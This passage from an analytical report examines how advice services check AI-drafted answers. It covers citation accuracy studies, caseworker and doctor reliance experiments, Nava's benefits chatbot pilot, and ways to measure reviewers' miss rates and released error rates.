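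The adviser's wording contributed to the mistake. She typed "bailiffs", so the search favoured pages about bailiffs, while the Scottish guidance refers to sheriff officers and attachment. A tool that required her to enter where the client lived, and then searched only that nation's pages, would probably have prevented the mistake.

Citizens Advice's *Powers of sheriff officers* says that a court document containing the words "grants warrant for all lawful execution" gives officers permission to enter. A draft that relied on this passage alone would cite a genuine Scottish source but leave out the separate order that officers need before they can take anything from a home. A client with an ordinary summary warrant might then think that officers could arrive at any moment and empty her living room.

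The supervisor therefore has to ask several questions that no citation will answer: where the client lives, whether the letter is a charge for payment or a notice of a visit, what date is on it, whether a sheriff has made an exceptional attachment order, and who will be at home. The answers also affect what the client can do next. According to CPAG, once she has received a charge for payment, she can apply for a time to pay order, which sets up a repayment plan and stops sheriff officers from taking action. The draft doesn't mention this, though it is probably the most useful thing anyone could tell her before next week.

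### How often citations hold up

Most of the measurements come from American legal research, where the sources are court judgments. The best-known study is *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Stanford researchers tested commercial research tools that use retrieval. According to the summary in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, a count that includes answers whose sources did not support them. General-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries in a separate study with different questions, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helped.

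The products behind the Stanford figures have changed a good deal since, and later tests have mostly examined narrower questions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether cited cases exist. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in two legal databases. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The failure rate fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a checker has more to look up.

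These were general chatbots, so the results don't show whether the commercial tools have improved. They do suggest that a service should not wait for better models to stop inventing sources, because software that copies links from an approved list can already solve most of the problem.

Even when a source is real, services still need to know whether it supports the statement. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can judge this by taking genuine citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altering some of them in controlled ways. The easiest version of the test substituted an unrelated case, while the hardest changed only the page number, so that the citation pointed to another part of the same judgment. Each model received the cited text and the paragraph citing it, and had to decide whether the text supported the paragraph.

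The 14 model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They missed errors because the page was on the right topic. The Dundee example was similar, as the cited passage and the client's question were both about forced entry for council tax.

Some of the apparent misses may not be real. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, so a neighbouring page sometimes does support the point. But this disagreement is too small to explain why GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning switched on, missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

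Suppose a service had a second model check 100 citations before the supervisor saw them, and ten of the citations pointed to the wrong page. At the rates Verma found for court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about four of the ten and wrongly flag about four of the 90 good ones. GPT-4o would catch six and wrongly flag 31. The supervisor would soon stop reading GPT-4o's warnings, and with Claude she would still have to find about six of the errors herself. Telling the models to check the cited page specifically improved their catch rates but also produced more false alarms.

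Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a more elaborate checker, which could search legal databases over several steps. With GPT-5, it caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted in extracts from briefs, including 83.2% of the statements changed to misrepresent a case but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. The published scores imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. Some of these mistakes arose because the checker could not always get the text or page numbers it needed. Advice services should be able to avoid that problem by linking only to pages that their reviewers can open.

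These results may not carry over directly to advice work. A page of public guidance is much shorter than a judgment, so the rule should be easier for both a model and a supervisor to find. But Verma excluded statutes and regulations, on which most benefits and debt advice depends, and did not test errors of the Dundee kind, in which the passage fully supports the sentence but comes from the wrong legal system. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which introduces another set of test questions based on American appeal cases, argues that existing tests do not reflect the claim-by-claim checking that lawyers do. This criticism applies even more strongly to advice services. A useful test for them would use questions from real advisers, with an expert marking each sentence of each draft against its source and the client's circumstances.

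### Whether people open the sources

A citation can improve accuracy only if somebody reads the source. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed what people do when they can check a chatbot's answer. They gave 199 people recruited online six multiple-choice questions each, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. The researchers had told the chatbot to always link to its sources. Participants could also click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

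Hardly any participants used the chatbot's links. Excluding other AI tools, participants visited about 1.7 pages per question, or some 2,000 pages over 1,194 answers. Only 1% of these pages came from the chatbot's links, so participants probably followed about 20 links in total. Many checked the answers with a search engine instead.

Whether people checked depended mainly on who they were. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited pages outside AI tools for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. The answer itself made no detectable difference, and participants were about as likely to check a correct answer as a wrong one.

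Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues think this is because participants started from the chatbot's answer and stopped once they found a page that agreed with it. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but asking a second model is not enough for a service, because one that searched the same approved list for the Dundee client would probably find the same English page.

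The participants had little at stake beyond ten pence a question, and the quiz was deliberately full of traps. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who remained may not be typical. Supervisors have a real client and a professional duty, and surely open more than 1% of links. But the differences between individuals should still worry a service, because one supervisor may open every source and another none, and their approvals will look identical in the records. A service could log whether the approver opened the links before she signed off, although a click does not prove that she read the page.

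Citations could also make matters worse by giving the impression that a draft has already been checked. Yazan and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this, because it did not compare answers with and without links. One participant did mention the chatbot's backing for its answers as a reason for trusting it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show reviewers the same wrong drafts with and without citations and count how many they approved.

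Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people checking claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate overall. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, it made them less accurate. This is a reason to show the reviewer the source's own words, not just the model's summary of them.

### Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles

Nava PBC, an American company that builds technology for public services, designed a chatbot on this principle. The chatbot is for caseworkers who help families find and claim benefits such as Medicaid (health cover, mainly for people on low incomes) and SNAP (help with buying food). Caseworkers check the answers themselves, so this is self-approval. Nava PBC decided early in the project that all its experiments would work this way.

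The approved sources are the official manuals the caseworkers have trained on. American benefit rules often differ from state to state, and Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* gives the example of a caseworker in California getting the Medicaid requirements for Texas, which is another form of the Dundee problem. If the manuals don't contain the answer, the chatbot is instructed to say that it doesn't know.

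Its model writes a plain-language summary, then lists the documents and paragraph numbers it used. Ordinary software, not a language model, copies those paragraphs from the source and displays them under the summary with links. Because the model doesn't write the quotations, it cannot invent or reword them.

This guarantees the first property, apart from technical faults, and makes the third much easier to check, because the caseworker can read the summary and the original together. It does not guarantee the fifth. The model's report of which paragraphs it used is generated text and may be wrong. An accurate quotation also does not prove that the summary above it is accurate. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) goes too far in describing the tool as one that "prevents hallucinations". Nava's account of the design is more careful,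 and claims only to have made hallucinations much less likely.

Nava also had to decide how long each passage should be. A short quotation is easy to read but may leave out an exception, while a long one gives the model more context but is less likely to be read by a caseworker. The choice is harder because the manuals require college-level reading, whereas the chatbot's answers averaged a 10th to 12th grade level, suitable for pupils of about 15 to 18. A busy caseworker who sees a fairly clear summary above a difficult quotation will probably read only the summary.

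The pilot lasted 14 weeks and involved 61 caseworkers in six organisations in Los Angeles County. They used the chatbot inside Benefit Navigator, a website that many of them would have open anyway while helping clients. About 65% of those with access tried it, and they asked an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. If all 61 had access, about 40 people asked about 560 questions in total. Use fell during the pilot. It was higher at sites where staff saw new clients quickly than where they managed cases over a long period, and the heaviest users were at sites with active training and support from colleagues.

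Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. When asked whether they would recommend it, 40% of respondents were "promoters" and the net score (promoters minus detractors) was 11, so about 29% were detractors, who on the usual scale give six or less out of ten. Some caseworkers valued the citations. One liked being able to see where the information came from, and another trusted the chatbot more than Google, which might bring up a page from 2020.

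Nava PBC found that some caseworkers did not use the tool because they ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot it existed, while others felt they already knew the answer. Several other reasons concerned sources. The approved list covered state and federal programmes but not local shelters or hotlines. Caseworkers worried about passing on old rules and wanted every answer to show a "last updated" date. Some preferred to go to each programme's official website. Nava did not publish how much each reason contributed to the decline.

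The request for a date seems reasonable and easy to meet. A date would let a caseworker judge the second property for herself, provided it shows when somebody last checked the page against the law, not when the software last copied it. The preference for official websites is not necessarily a failure, since a caseworker who goes straight to the source is doing what the citation was supposed to encourage.

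Coverage of the pilot contains a small example of a citation problem. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short summary of Nava's report, says that the tool reduced learning costs, meaning the effort caseworkers spend finding out the rules. Chen and colleagues call the evidence on this promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. The summary's source is real, current and on the right subject, but it does not quite support the statement.

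We cannot tell from the pilot whether the citations made caseworkers more accurate. Chen and colleagues did not report how often anyone opened a link or noticed that a quotation and a summary disagreed. Their separate experiment with 125 caseworkers examined how seeing AI-generated answers affected accuracy, not whether the citations helped.

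## How often reviewers catch a wrong draft

Sign-off is based on the assumption that a competent person who reads a wrong answer will usually notice the error. Courts make the same assumption. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined New York's rules and guidelines on AI in legal work and concluded that they treat careful human review as sufficient protection, without any body of evidence on how often reviewers catch mistakes.

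Reviewers over-rely on AI when they accept a wrong draft and under-rely on it when they reject or ignore a right one. Both errors have to be measured, because a reviewer can avoid under-reliance by approving every draft, or over-reliance by rejecting every draft.

### What caseworkers did with a chatbot's suggestions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to advice work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average. Each caseworker got 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the food assistance programme. The researchers based the questions on mistakes government agencies had made in real cases, and at least two experts who had audited such cases confirmed each answer.

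Each question came with a card describing the client. In one question, a client aged 60 or over wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. This client can deduct it, but a younger client without a disability could not.

A control group of 31 caseworkers answered unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The suggestions were real language model output, but the researchers decided beforehand which caseworkers would see right ones and which would see wrong ones, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. Where the models had made several different mistakes on a question, the experts helped pick the most plausible one.

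| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average score | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

Even a poor chatbot that was right 60% of the time helped on average, because the caseworkers got about half of these questions wrong on their own. The averages are little guide to what happens when a particular suggestion is wrong, which is the case sign-off exists for.

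### When the suggestion was wrong

Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest, and the control group got only 38% of them right. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got 18.5% right, slightly worse than guessing.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
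|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 73% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 22% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 13% | 68% | 17% |

Caseworkers with a wrong suggestion therefore gave a wrong answer about 81% of the time. Some of them may have rejected the suggestion and then picked a different wrong answer, and many would have been wrong anyway, so this figure is not quite a miss rate. The drop from 38% to 18.5% correct is a better measure of the damage. With wrong suggestions, caseworkers missed about half of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

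Accuracy fell most steeply on the easy questions. Three quarters of the control group answered these correctly, but only 30% of caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion did. Luck may exaggerate this result somewhat, since there were only four easy questions and the researchers classed them as easy because the control group had done well on them. But accuracy on the medium questions fell by nearly the same proportion.

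The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the chatbot accuracy at which caseworkers do equally well with and without the chatbot. It equals (N − W) / (R − W), where N is the caseworkers' score with no suggestion, W their score with a wrong one and R their score with a right one. This assumes that caseworkers treat suggestions the same way however reliable the chatbot is. In support of this, Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with better and worse chatbots.

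On hard questions, almost any chatbot is an improvement, because the caseworkers were only guessing without one. On easy questions, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time does about as much harm as good. Nava's chatbot got 76% of the questions right when the researchers asked them without listing the possible answers, though it presumably did better on the easy ones. An adviser who uses a tool even for questions she could answer herself takes a risk for very little benefit.

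### Correct suggestions that went unused

Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots scored 76%, though they could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's when its accuracy reached about 80%, and the gap became pronounced above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every chatbot suggestion was correct, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

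The researchers attribute this to a lack of trust, but trust alone would not solve the problem, because the caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More than half of them had a chatbot in the top group, and they could not be expected to tell 96% from 100%. But another 26 had a chatbot that was wrong on at least 12 of the 45 questions, and a correlation this close to zero suggests that most of them did not notice.

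Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions. Those who had agreed with it more often on earlier questions were more likely to agree on later ones. Gosciak and colleagues infer that agreement depended mainly on a caseworker's general inclination to agree, and hardly at all on whether the suggestion was right. Caseworkers who decide this way will reject good suggestions from an accurate chatbot and accept bad ones from a poor one.

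Gosciak and colleagues consider under-reliance the much larger problem as chatbots improve. The arithmetic supports this view, at least for their experiment. If a chatbot were right on 90 of 100 questions like the 35 above, caseworkers would get about 24 wrong despite a correct suggestion and about eight wrong after an incorrect one.

Under-reliance usually does less harm in sign-off than it did in the experiment. There, a caseworker who ignored a correct suggestion had to choose another answer, which was always wrong. A supervisor who rejects a correct draft writes her own reply, which will often be correct too, so she mainly loses time. If she approves a wrong draft, the client gets it. A service that mainly wants protection from mistakes should therefore give over-reliance more weight than it gets in the paper on the experiment.

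### What the experiment left out

Several features of the experiment probably made wrong suggestions harder to catch than they would be in an advice centre. The questions were deliberately difficult, and caseworkers said that only about half resembled their everyday work. Caseworkers were not supposed to look anything up, and the suggestions came without sources. They spent about 37 seconds on a typical question, with no client waiting for the answer. Halfway through, more than a third failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main results because caseworkers get distracted in their everyday work too. Leaving them out gave similar results.

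Other features made the task easier than real review. The right answer was always among the options on the screen, so caseworkers only had to recognise it. The card also gave them every fact they needed, so no suggestion was wrong for the reason in the Leeds case, where someone had failed to ask about a court judgment. But four of the 45 questions depended on a combination of facts about the client, and caseworkers did worse on these with or without a chatbot.

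The biggest difference between the study by Gosciak and colleagues and draft review is the task. The caseworkers answered questions with help available. They didn't have to approve or reject a draft and take responsibility for it, and that responsibility might make people more careful. The caseworkers were also advisers, whereas many services have supervisors approve drafts.

### Doctors and planted errors

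Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary-care doctors around Baltimore and Washington to check and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error. One doctor caught all four.

The errors were a misspelt medicine, outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and general advice on stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Five of the doctors flagged the draft about the child.

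Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least another 20% must have edited each draft but left the error in. An advice service therefore cannot assume that a supervisor who edited a draft also checked the law.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful for the other four. If so, supervisors could miss a larger share of the wrong drafts when a tool is more accurate, because a supervisor who has approved 50 good drafts in a row will not expect the next one to be wrong.

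Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. This seems too strong, since the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in a discussion of the simulation in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. An expert who knows what a good answer contains can notice that part of it is missing, although the doctors didn't do so very often.

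The simulation had only 20 participants and four errors. Medical Economics' report mentions no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it is unclear how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. Doctors may also take more care with real patients. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. This suggests that doctors don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen, but it is weaker evidence that they catch errors, since many doctors in the simulation also edited drafts without finding the mistake.

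Much of this applies to advice work, where a supervisor also reads fluent, mostly correct drafts while other work is waiting. She may be worse placed than a doctor, because she usually knows only what the adviser has typed about the client. But she is better placed in other ways. Benefit and debt rules are mostly written down in public guidance, so she can check a draft against them, and a tool like Caddy already provides the links. She can also message the adviser for a missing fact while the client is still on the phone. The exact miss rates don't apply to advice work, because they depend on which errors the researchers chose and how well they hid them.

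### When research makes reviewers more confident in a wrong answer

The doctors and caseworkers might have done better if they had looked things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested roughly this idea in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who has just read a convincing draft may start her research already believing it.

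In one study, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. Then they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated their estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Finally, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

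Researching the model's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group of 39 people who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Such support was easy to find because a wrong answer usually contains several true statements.

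The participants moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But their final accuracy was about 74%, and they could have got 75% by accepting every answer without doing any research. A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers averaged 73%, and their scores varied much more. The two best, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 main participants, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. This group is too small to prove much, but its results raise the possibility that seeing the model's answer holds back the best researchers.

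These participants were mostly not lawyers or surgeons, and a freelancer searching the open web has a harder job than a supervisor with AdviserNet. But they worked in the same order as the supervisor does in the usual design, where she reads the draft and then opens the cited page to see whether it agrees. In the Dundee case the page would agree, so opening it would make her more confident in the wrong answer.

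### Whether supervisors would do better

One could object that supervisors know more than the people in these experiments. Only 4% of the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study, who cover a dozen or more programmes, said they were very familiar with the material. A supervisor who has specialised in debt for 15 years would not be guessing at debt questions.

There is good evidence that knowing the subject helps. Recchia and colleagues re-examined data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded because they knew things the model did not. On general knowledge questions, participants were more likely to be right when they had exchanged few messages with the model. This is consistent with participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise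 relying on the model. They also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than either alone where people were better than the AI to begin with.

So a supervisor should be good at catching wrong drafts on questions she can answer better than the model. Some of her advantage will disappear as models improve, but not the part that comes from knowing local practice or knowing which facts advisers tend to forget to ask about.

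But reviewers can miss an error even when they know the right answer. Most caseworkers would have answered the easy questions correctly if nobody had suggested a wrong answer. The doctors in the simulation surely knew that ketoacidosis is an emergency, yet 15 of the 20 failed to flag the draft. Among the caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy, although none of them had a supervisor's specialist training.

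A fair guess is that supervisors would miss fewer wrong drafts than the caseworkers did, but still a good many. Caddy's supervisors did not approve about a fifth of its drafts as written, so they were at least not approving everything.

### Answering before seeing the draft

If a supervisor writes down her own answer before reading the draft, the draft cannot influence it, and she can then check where the two disagree. But everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiments recorded an estimate first, and many still became more confident in wrong answers. The experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it may have helped a little. It probably helps most when people already have some idea of the answer. In one of their experiments, with 192 people recruited online, the first estimates were right only 55% of the time on questions with two options.

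In the same experiment, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. When the model's own answer was wrong, this group was more accurate than the others. Its overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a statistically reliable difference. The researchers also had not planned in advance the analysis that showed the benefit on wrong answers. It is still one of the more promising results, and a service could try it with little effort by having the tool write a short case against its own draft. A list of things to research looks less useful. Recchia and colleagues gave half of the 106 freelancers research questions written by the model, and this did not improve their accuracy.

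A supervisor who answers every question in full before reading the draft does the work the tool was meant to save. A quicker method would be to read only the adviser's question first and list the facts the answer will depend on. For the man in Leeds, she might write "last payment, acknowledgement, judgment". She would then see that there is no mention of a judgment in either the draft or the adviser's question.

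Fox and colleagues provide some evidence for listing facts first. They studied AI models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. When the researchers removed a fact from a note, most of the models did little better than chance at telling the incomplete note from the complete one. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of the two methods still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions. The result may not apply to people, since the doctors in the simulation did not have the models' special difficulty with omissions. A list that a model draws up from the adviser's question would also leave out a judgment that nobody has mentioned, unless the service has told the model to ask about judgments in every case of this kind.

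### Showing how sure the model is

Caseworkers could not tell which suggestions were reliable, so a well-calibrated confidence score would be valuable. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the drafts marked "80%" are right. A supervisor could use these scores to spend more time on the doubtful drafts.

Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring such scores, but cite earlier research in which the scores did not improve accuracy when people and models tended to make the same mistakes. If the model's draft misses the rule for public housing tenants and the supervisor does too, the score will be high and the supervisor will see no reason to disagree. A score also covers only the question the adviser typed, so a draft that misses the judgment in the Leeds case could still score highly.

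General warnings are easier to add and appear to do less. Gosciak and colleagues describe the evidence that such warnings work as limited, and worry that the warnings also make people distrust correct answers. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but this didn't help them much because they still had to work out when it was wrong. If every draft says "AI can make mistakes", the warning gives a supervisor no reason to check one draft more closely than another.

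### Highlighting the cited passage

Gosciak and colleagues propose showing people the source's exact words, as Nava's chatbot does, so that they use more of the correct suggestions. They did not test this, but have begun follow-up work on whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy. They cite earlier research in which citations increased people's stated trust in an answer. More trust would lead people to accept more correct suggestions, but also more wrong ones unless they read the quoted passage and notice when it doesn't fit.

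Highlighting does little to reveal omissions, and may distract the reviewer from an exception two paragraphs below. In Recchia and colleagues' study, freelancers became too confident after finding partial support for an answer, and a highlighted passage gives the reviewer partial support before she has looked for any. A better design might also highlight the parts of the page that limit the rule, such as "unless", "except" and "in Scotland". This would be simple to build and to test against ordinary highlighting, using drafts known to be wrong.

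### Planting known errors

A service can measure its miss rate by mixing drafts that contain deliberate mistakes with real ones and counting how many of the flawed drafts its supervisors approve. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Biro and colleagues' simulation was a small test of this kind, and it provided information that the doctors' opinions of the tool did not.

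Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by changing what they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of an AI model that reviewed drafts by looking up figures. About 30% of the drafts contained errors. When the researchers told the model that only 3% contained errors, it made about seven fewer checks per draft. They caution that the result is not direct evidence about people, but it matches Biro and colleagues' explanation of why the doctors missed so much.

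A tool like Caddy can hold back a planted draft even if the supervisor approves it, and notify her at once that it was a test. Attaching the test to an old question is safest, because no client is waiting for the answer. Where advisers approve drafts themselves, they may be reading them while the client is on the line, so the service would have to run the test as a separate exercise.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all invented statutes, supervisors will get good at spotting invented statutes. They should cover all the ways real drafts go wrong, including the omissions that are hardest to spot. The service will also need to plant a reasonable number of errors. If supervisors approve 20 of 50, the measured miss rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 54%. The measured rate may also be too low, because supervisors who know about the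 tests will probably read more carefully than usual.

Supervisors may feel that the service is trying to catch them out. It should help to tell them about the scheme beforehand and to use the results to improve the tool and the training before judging anyone's performance. The scheme is the most useful of the five remedies for a service that wants to know whether sign-off works, because without a measured miss rate the service cannot tell whether any of the others has made a difference.

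### Rotating reviewers

Reviewers differ widely in how many errors they catch. Only one of 20 doctors caught every error, and some caseworkers were more inclined than others to agree with the chatbot. If the same supervisor always checks the same advisers' drafts, the kinds of error she tends to miss will go uncaught in their work, and the advisers may learn what she lets through. Rotating reviewers spreads this risk and gives a colleague the chance to notice a mistake that the tool keeps making. It could also reduce fatigue, if it gives people a break from reviewing.

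Rotation by itself does little to the average miss rate, because each draft still gets only one reader. Having two people read the same draft lowers it more. If two reviewers each miss 65% of errors independently, 42% of errors will get past both. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar benefit from combining AI systems. Of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate as reviewers are added.

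Adding a second reader doubles the demand on supervisors, who were already in short supply before the tool arrived. The second reader also helps only if they know things the first doesn't. Two debt specialists who trained in the same Manchester office would probably both approve a draft that warned a woman in Dundee about "bailiffs", whereas a colleague from Glasgow would likely notice the error, because sheriff officers enforce debts in Scotland.

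## What an approval rate says about accuracy

To work out how many wrong answers reach its clients, a service needs to know how many drafts were wrong to begin with and what share of those its supervisors miss. The approval rate is the easiest figure to get, since the software records every decision, but a service can learn very little about accuracy from it alone.

### From drafts to released answers

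Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- The accuracy of the drafts is the share that are right before anyone reviews them.
- The approval rate is the share of drafts that reviewers pass.
- The miss rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers pass.
- The released error rate is the share of approved answers that are wrong.

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts, of which 300 are wrong. Supervisors approve 120 (40%) of the wrong drafts and 679 (97%) of the 700 right ones. Of the 799 drafts they approve, 15% are wrong.

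For the general case, let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, m the miss rate and w the share of right drafts that supervisors reject. A share em of all drafts is both wrong and approved, and a share (1 − e)(1 − w) is both right and approved. This gives:

approval rate = em + (1 − e)(1 − w)

released error rate = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − w))

Both formulas treat a draft as either right or wrong and cover only drafts that supervisors approve unchanged. A service should separately count the answers that supervisors edit or write themselves, because those can be wrong too.

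### What 80% approval can mean

Each row of this table starts with 1,000 drafts and ends with an approval rate of 80%, give or take a rounding error.

| Situation | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts passed | Right drafts rejected | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors make no mistakes | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Good tool, fussy supervisors | 100 | 50 | 150 | 6% |
| Supervisors' mistakes cancel out | 200 | 80 | 80 | 10% |
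| The example above | 300 | 120 | 21 | 15% |
| Supervisors approve at random | 300 | 240 | 140 | 30% |

In the bottom row, supervisors approve four drafts in five without reading them, so an approved answer is as likely to be wrong as any other draft. Review lowers the error rate among approved answers only if supervisors approve a smaller share of the wrong drafts than of the right ones.

An 80% approval rate means the tool is right 80% of the time only if the number of wrong drafts that supervisors approve equals the number of correct drafts they reject. In the row of the table where this is so, 10% of the released answers are still wrong. In the other rows, the tool's accuracy ranges from 70% to 90%.

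Caddy's 80% is a figure of this kind. Nobody has published what counted as sufficient quality or how it was judged, as Sargeant (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research. A supervisor might reject a draft for being long-winded, or pass one that is nearly right because a client is waiting.

A rising approval rate is no easier to interpret, because better drafts and less careful checking can both raise it. Suppose the rate in the 15% example rises from 80% to 86%. If the tool has improved and only 20% of its drafts are now wrong, the released error rate falls to about 9%. If supervisors have instead grown tired and now miss 59% of the wrong drafts, the approval rate is the same 86%, but the released error rate is about 21%.

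### Marking approved answers blind

The most direct way to find the error rate among released answers is to have a second expert mark a random sample of them. She should not know who approved each answer, or whether a model or a person wrote it. The service can hide the writer by mixing in answers that supervisors wrote from scratch.

Labelling a document as AI-written can lower the mark a reviewer gives it. Sargeant describes an experiment by Harašta and others in which 75 Czech lawyers and law students scored two versions of a legal document, one labelled as written by AI and the other as written by a person. People had written both, and the researchers swapped the labels for half of the participants. Documents averaged 4.21 out of 5 for correctness with the AI label and 4.69 with the human label.

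Layout can also reveal whether a person or a model wrote an answer. For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), researchers gave a model the legal citation tests that student-run American law journals set for applicants. They copied its answers into the same format as the applicants' scripts, and where possible the journals marked them blind with the usual scoring guide. Blind marking was sometimes impractical, and one of the six journals never returned its scores. An advice service would have less trouble because the answers are short and already in its own system.

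If the expert also marks some rejected drafts, the service can work out all four quantities. In the 15% example, she would find that about one in ten of the rejected drafts was right. Using this and the approval rate, the service can calculate that 30% of all drafts were wrong and that supervisors missed 40% of the wrong ones.

She also needs a recording of the call or the client's letters. With only the adviser's typed question and the answer, she would probably approve the draft for the man in Leeds, as the supervisor did. The recording or letters would give her a chance to notice that nobody asked about a court judgment.

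Having another model mark the answers could save a service money. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared marks given by models with those given by a human committee, using scripts that models had written for a Polish legal qualifying exam. The marks for style were similar. On substance, the models marked far too generously and largely missed the weaknesses in law and logic that the committee found. Models have improved since, but a service would still have to check a model's marks against an expert's before relying on them.

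### Working back from planted errors

Planted errors give a service an estimate of its miss rate, and planting drafts known to be right would also show how often supervisors reject good ones. With the approval rate A, the service can then rearrange the first formula to find how many real drafts are wrong:

e = (1 − w − A) / (1 − w − m)

The result depends heavily on the miss rate, which a test with only 50 planted errors leaves uncertain. If supervisors approve 80% of drafts and reject 3% of the correct ones, a miss rate of 28% would mean that about 9% of released answers are wrong, while a miss rate of 54% would mean about 27% are. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, so planted errors are better for monitoring supervisors' attention, and blind marking is better for estimating how many errors reach clients.

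### Comparing with advisers who have no tool

A service with a released error rate of 15% may have given wrong answers just as often before it used the tool. To find out, it can randomly assign some questions to the tool and others to a supervisor, as before, and have an expert mark all the answers without knowing which method produced them.

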